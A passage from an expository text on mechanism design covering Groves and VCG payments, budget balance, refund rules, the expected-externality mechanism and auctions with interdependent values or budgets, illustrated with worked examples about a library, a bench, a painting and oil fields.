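Here $\ell_a$ is the lowest total value of $a$ across the participant's possible values for which $a$ is efficient, and $d_{ab}$ is the smallest amount by which the total value of $a$ exceeds that of $b$ across those same possible values. The limit $\ell_a$ keeps participants from losing by taking part, and $d_{ab}$ keeps them from preferring to claim $b$. In the last example, $\ell_A=7$, $\ell_B=5$ and $d_{AB}=1$, so $h_B$ is 5, $h_A$ is 6 and the price of A is $6-3=3$.

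Finding the largest terms that satisfy the limits is the same problem as finding the shortest routes on a map, with the limits as road lengths. The solution makes every $h_a$ as large as possible at once, so the seller never has to accept a lower price for one outcome to get a higher price for another. Prasad and colleagues prove that the resulting mechanism earns the most revenue of any mechanism that is efficient, truthful and acceptable to participants. They leave open how to compute the limits, a task that could be hard when many packages are for sale.

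### When kinks matter

The fountain on the road shows that a domain without gaps can still allow other payments. The resident's value for a fountain at a fixed spot, plotted against where she lives, peaks at that spot. The town can use any charge that changes by no more than 1 per kilometer, so the earlier charge of 0.50 per kilometer is one of many that work.

Holmström's proof excluded kinks in general, but only some kinks make other payments possible. *On the uniqueness of Groves mechanisms and the payoff equivalence principle* (Carbajal, 2010) gives a weaker condition that allows the harmless ones. As Yoon restates it, the condition applies wherever the greatest total value changes smoothly with a participant's type, which here is the location of the resident's house. At each such point, the slope of the participant's value for the chosen outcome must be no greater just before it than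 just after, in every direction, which rules out a sharp peak. Under some regularity assumptions, this condition is necessary and sufficient for Groves payments to be the only ones possible.

This is because the total value of a fixed outcome cannot exceed the greatest possible total, and equals it for the type that makes the outcome efficient. If the greatest total is smooth at that type, the fixed outcome's total can be smooth or have a sharp peak there, but it can't have a sharp dip. Carbajal's condition rules out the peak, so the fixed outcome's total must be smooth there, and Holmström's argument applies.

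Suppose the town is placing a garbage dump on the road instead, and the resident's value is her distance from it. For a dump at a fixed spot, her value dips where her house is next to it. The efficient choice is the end of the road farther from her house, so her house is never next to the chosen spot, where the dip would occur. If the town charged more for one end, a resident near the middle would lie about her location to save money. So the charge must be the same for both ends, as it is with Groves payments.

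### Why payments seldom sum to zero

A seller is usually glad to keep the payments, but a town that uses VCG to make a decision may not want to profit from its residents. Suppose again that a library costs 90 and three residents will each pay 30 if the town builds it. They value it at 50, 25 and 25, which adds up to more than the cost, so the town builds it. The resident who values it at 50 is pivotal, because the other two each lose 5 after paying their share. She pays an extra 10, which is their combined loss, so the town collects 10 more than the library costs.

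The town can't divide the extra 10 equally, because a resident could then profit by understating their value. If one of the other two residents reported 20 instead of 25, the town would still build the library, but the pivotal resident would pay an extra 15 instead of 10, and everyone's refund would rise from 3.33 to 5.

A smaller project shows that no choice of free terms solves the problem. Two neighbors are considering a bench that costs 10, with each paying 5, and each may value it at anything from 0 to 10. Let $W(v_1,v_2)$ be the total value minus the cost if they build the bench, and zero if they don't. The two Groves payments add up to

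$$h_1(v_2)+h_2(v_1)-W(v_1,v_2).$$

If Groves payments always balanced the budget, raising one neighbor's value from 4 to 8 would change $W$ by the same amount whatever the other's value is. But $W$ rises from 0 to 2 if the other values the bench at 4, and from 2 to 6 if the other values it at 8. Since the possible values form an interval, only Groves payments are truthful and efficient, so no truthful and efficient rule always balances the budget.

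If each neighbor could value the bench only at 4 or 8, they wouldn't need any payments beyond their shares. The efficient rule is to build it unless both values are 4. If one neighbor reports 8, the bench is built whatever the other reports. If one reports 4, the other gets the outcome they prefer by reporting truthfully. More generally, d'Aspremont, Crémer and Gérard-Varet find in *Incentives and the Existence of Pareto-Optimal Revelation Mechanisms* that a truthful, efficient and balanced mechanism exists whenever each participant has only two possible types.

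Even without gaps, the payments balance for some decisions. Suppose three residents each want a fountain near their own house. The efficient spot is the middle house. For any resident, the other two residents' total distance to the fountain is the same wherever it stands between their houses, so nobody's report affects the others' total. All the pivot payments are therefore zero.

### Returning part of the money

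When the payments can't balance, a designer can still return some of the surplus. The Bailey-Cavallo rule, which earlier returned part of the price of the painting, gives each of $n$ participants $1/n$ of the smallest total that VCG could collect if that participant's report varied and the others stayed fixed. *Undominated Groves Mechanisms* shows that this never causes a deficit, because each of these smallest totals is at most the total VCG actually collects, so the $n$ refunds together can't exceed it.

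The rule works well for identical items. With $m$ items, each bidder receives $m/n$ times the $(m+1)$th highest of the others' bids. Suppose Ada, Ben, Cleo and a fourth buyer bid 10, 8, 5 and 3 for the two prints. Ada and Ben pay 5 each. The first three buyers each get back half of 3, and the fourth gets half of 5, so the refunds total 7 and the seller keeps 3. In general, the seller keeps

$$\frac{m(m+1)}{n}\,(b_{m+1}-b_{m+2}),$$

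which becomes small when there are many bidders.

Other refund rules return more for some bids and less for others. *Welfare Undominated Groves Mechanisms* (Apt, Conitzer and colleagues, 2008) lists all the best refund rules among those that treat bidders alike and calculate each refund as a weighted sum of the others' ranked bids, plus a constant. One of these rules, for two prints and four buyers, gives each buyer the second-highest of the others' bids minus half of the highest. It returns all the money collected when the top two bids are equal, but the refund can be negative, so a losing buyer may have to pay.

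Apt and colleagues prove that, for a public project with equal cost shares, no Groves mechanism that avoids deficits can make the residents as a group better off than VCG in some cases without making them worse off in others. The Bailey-Cavallo refunds are always zero here, because each resident could make a report that leaves nobody pivotal.

Unequal shares can change this. Suppose three residents' shares of a library's cost are 10, 20 and 60, and the second and third residents value the library at 50 and 10. If the first resident reports a low value, the third resident blocks the library and pays at least 20. If the first resident reports a value high enough to get the library built, the first resident pays 20, because the other two lose 20 between them. The town collects at least 20 in every case, so it can safely return a third of that.

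A group can sometimes keep more by giving up a little efficiency. In the sale of the painting with bids of 10, 8 and 5, the organizer could exclude one bidder at random, hold a second-price auction between the other two, and give the proceeds to the excluded bidder. This is truthful and balanced. The bidder who values the painting at 10 wins two times out of three, and the bidder who values it at 8 wins otherwise, so the bidders' total gain averages 9.33. With Bailey-Cavallo refunds, the total gain is 8 because the seller keeps 2.

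### Honesty that pays on average

The budget can balance without loss of efficiency if the designer requires only that honesty maximize each participant's expected payoff when the others are honest. *Incentives and Incomplete Information* (d’Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, 1979) presents such a mechanism, now known as the *expected-externality mechanism*.

Let $g_i(r_i)$ be the others' average total value at the chosen outcome when participant $i$ reports $r_i$ and the others are honest. The average is over the values the others might have, not their actual reports. Participant $i$ receives

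$$g_i(r_i)-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}g_j(r_j).$$

Each participant therefore receives the expected effect of their report on the others, and the others split the cost. The payments add up to zero for any set of reports. Honesty is best on average because $i$'s expected gain is the expected total value minus an amount that $i$'s report can't change.

For the bench, suppose each neighbor's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. A neighbor who reports $v$ then has $g(v)=\big(25-(v-5)^2\big)/20$, so the neighbor with value $v_1$ pays the one with value $v_2$

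$$\frac{(v_1-5)^2-(v_2-5)^2}{20}.$$

The neighbor whose value is farther from the cost share pays the other. If the first neighbor's value is 8 and the second's is 4, they build the bench and the first pays the second 0.40. VCG would charge the first neighbor 1, and that money would have to leave the group.

The weaker guarantee matters if the neighbors know each other well. A neighbor who values the bench at 8 and knows that the other will report 4 can report just over 6. They still build the bench, and she pays almost nothing.

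The next table compares the average payments on top of the cost share under the two rules. A negative figure means that the neighbor receives money.

| Neighbor's value | VCG | Expected externality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.00 | −0.42 |
| 8 | 0.45 | 0.03 |

The difference is 0.42 in every row, up to rounding. d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet prove in *On Bayesian Incentive Compatible Mechanisms* that this has to happen. If participants' values are independent and everything changes smoothly, any efficient mechanism that makes honesty best on average must charge the same expected payments as a Groves mechanism, apart from a constant for each participant. The actual payments can differ much more. This is also why GSP earned the same as VCG on average, but not in each auction, in an efficient equilibrium among advertisers who don't know each other's values.

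The expected-externality mechanism has two practical drawbacks. The designer needs to know how the values are distributed, and some people would rather not take part. A neighbor with value $v$ gains $v^2/20-0.83$ on average, so anyone who values the bench at less than about 4.1 loses on average.

The mechanism also assumes that one participant's value reveals nothing about another's. d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet call this assumption very restrictive and prove that balanced mechanisms exist under a weaker condition when each participant has finitely many possible types. In *Balanced Bayesian Mechanisms*, d'Aspremont, Crémer and Gérard-Varet later found a condition more general than all the earlier ones.

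### When one buyer's information changes another's value

Two companies bid for an oil field after each has run a private test. The first company's result is 10 and the second's is 6. To each company, the field is worth its own result plus half of its rival's, so it is worth 13 to the first and 11 to the second. Neither company can bid its own value, because it doesn't know its rival's result.

Suppose the seller instead asks for the test results, calculates the values and charges the winner what the field is worth to the loser. If the companies report honestly, the result is efficient and the price is 11. That price includes half of the winner's own report, so if the winner reports 6.10 instead of 10, it still wins and pays only 9.05. Standard VCG is truthful because a bidder's report doesn't affect the others' values, but here the winner's report affects the loser's calculated value.

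The seller can fix this by charging the winner what the field would be worth to it if its result were the lowest it could have reported and still won. Here the lowest winning report is 6, so the price is $6+3=9$, whatever the winner actually reports.

In *Efficient Auctions*, Dasgupta and Maskin (2000) design a version that doesn't require the seller to know how the test results affect the values. Each company submits a bid that depends on its rival's value. The company with a result of 10 bids 7.50 plus half of its rival's value, and the company with a result of 6 bids 4.50 plus half of its rival's. The seller finds the two values that satisfy both bids, 13 and 11. The price is the bid at which the loser would just match the winner, which solves $p=4.50+p/2$ and is again 9.

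With only two companies, an ordinary second-price auction also has an efficient equilibrium. Each company bids what the field would be worth if its rival had the same result as its own, so the bids are 15 and 9, and the winner pays 9.

A third bidder can break this. In an example from Dasgupta and Maskin, three buyers with information $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ value an item at

$$v_1=s_1+\tfrac12 s_2+\tfrac14 s_3,\qquad v_2=s_2+\tfrac14 s_1+\tfrac12 s_3,\qquad v_3=s_3.$$

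Suppose $s_1 = s_2 = 1$. Buyer 1 should win if $s_3$ is slightly below 1, and buyer 2 should win if it is slightly above 1. But in a second-price auction buyers 1 and 2 can't base their bids on $s_3$, so the item sometimes goes to the wrong buyer. Bids that depend on the other buyers' values solve this problem.

The solution requires a buyer's information to affect their own value more than it affects a close rival's. Suppose two oil drillers have different costs, and only driller 1 knows the size $s$ of the reserve. The field is worth $2s-1$ to driller 1 and $3s-2$ to driller 2, so driller 1 should get it if $s$ is 0.8 and driller 2 should get it if $s$ is 1.5. If $s$ is 1.5, driller 1 could gain a field worth 2 by claiming that $s$ is 0.8, so driller 1 will report honestly only if the payment for reporting 1.5 is at least 2 higher than the payment for reporting 0.8. But if $s$ is 0.8, the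 field is worth only 0.6 to driller 1, who would report 1.5 to collect the extra money, so no payments can prevent both lies. Dasgupta and Maskin assume that only the winner can check how much oil there was. If others could verify the amount, a contract with royalties might avoid the problem.

Efficiency is also harder to achieve when a buyer has several separate pieces of information. A company might be willing to pay the same amount for a field whether it has low costs and a poor test result or high costs and a good result, but only the test result matters to its rivals. Dasgupta and Maskin show that no auction is efficient in general when buyers have such information, though theirs does as well as any auction can in a broad class of cases.

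Even where their auction is efficient, honesty is no longer a dominant strategy. It is best whatever the others know, but only if they are honest too. For example, if the company with a result of 6 acts as if its result were 9, the other company wins but pays 13.50 for a field worth 13. Chung and Ely (2019), in *Efficient and Dominance Solvable Auctions with Interdependent Valuations*, point out that such auctions have many other equilibria, most of them inefficient.

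Chung and Ely show that with two bidders, repeatedly removing strategies rules out the bad equilibria if each bidder's information affects their own value more than the other's. The same process singled out honest bidding in the clinching auction. With more bidders, it needs a stricter condition. If each bidder's value is their own information plus a fraction $\beta$ of everyone else's, the process works for Chung and Ely's auction only if the others' information combined counts for less than the bidder's own. So $\beta$ must be below 1 with two bidders and below one quarter with five.

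### Wealth and budgets

Quasilinear utility fails when the amount a buyer would pay for an item depends on how much she has already spent. Suppose a buyer has 100, and her satisfaction is the number of items she gets plus the square root of her remaining money. She would pay up to 19 for one item, since $1+\sqrt{81}=10$, which is her satisfaction if she buys nothing. She would pay up to 36 for two. Under the multi-unit Vickrey rule, she would seem to have values of 19 for the first item and 17 for the second.

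A bidder and her rival compete for two identical items, and the rival bids 18 for one and $x$ for another. If she bids 19 and 17, she wins one item and pays $x$. When $x$ is zero, her satisfaction is 11, but raising her second bid to 18.50 would win her both items for 18 and increase her satisfaction to 11.06. When $x$ is 17, the same change would win her both items for 35 but reduce her satisfaction from 10.11 to 10.06. Her best bid for the second item depends on what the first will cost, so she has no dominant strategy.

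Wealth can also make the greatest total value meaningless. Suppose the collector would pay at most 10 for the painting but would sell it for no less than 14 if she owned it, and a museum values it at 12. Whichever of them owns the painting, the other won't offer enough to buy it, so no trade could make both better off. There is then no single total to maximize, and an auction can aim only for an allocation that leaves no such trades.

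Budgets can conflict with efficiency even when there is only one item. Suppose a company values a license at 85 but can pay only 65, and a rival values it at 70. The efficient outcome, meaning the one with the greatest total value, is for the company to win. By the earlier argument for one item, winning must cost the company 70 more than losing, which it can't afford unless the seller pays it when it loses.

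If each buyer wants only one of several identical items, the highest-losing-bid rule still works despite both problems. Each buyer faces one price and needs to know only the most they are willing and able to pay. The company bids 65 and loses to its rival. This outcome doesn't maximize total value, but the company couldn't afford to buy the license from its rival afterwards, so there is no further trade that both would accept.

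An open auction can help buyers who want several items. In the clinching auction, the buyer with 100 would know the price of her first item before deciding about the second. If she got the first item free, she would keep bidding for another until the price reached 19. If she paid 17 for the first, she would stop at about 17.20. She could therefore respond correctly to any rival whose bids don't depend on hers.

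For public goods, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet mention a 1977 model by Groves and Ledyard that doesn't assume quasilinear utility. Participants report only how much they would pay for a little more of the good, and the model uses quadratic approximations to balance the budget. It relies on Nash equilibrium, so each participant's best report again depends on what the others report.
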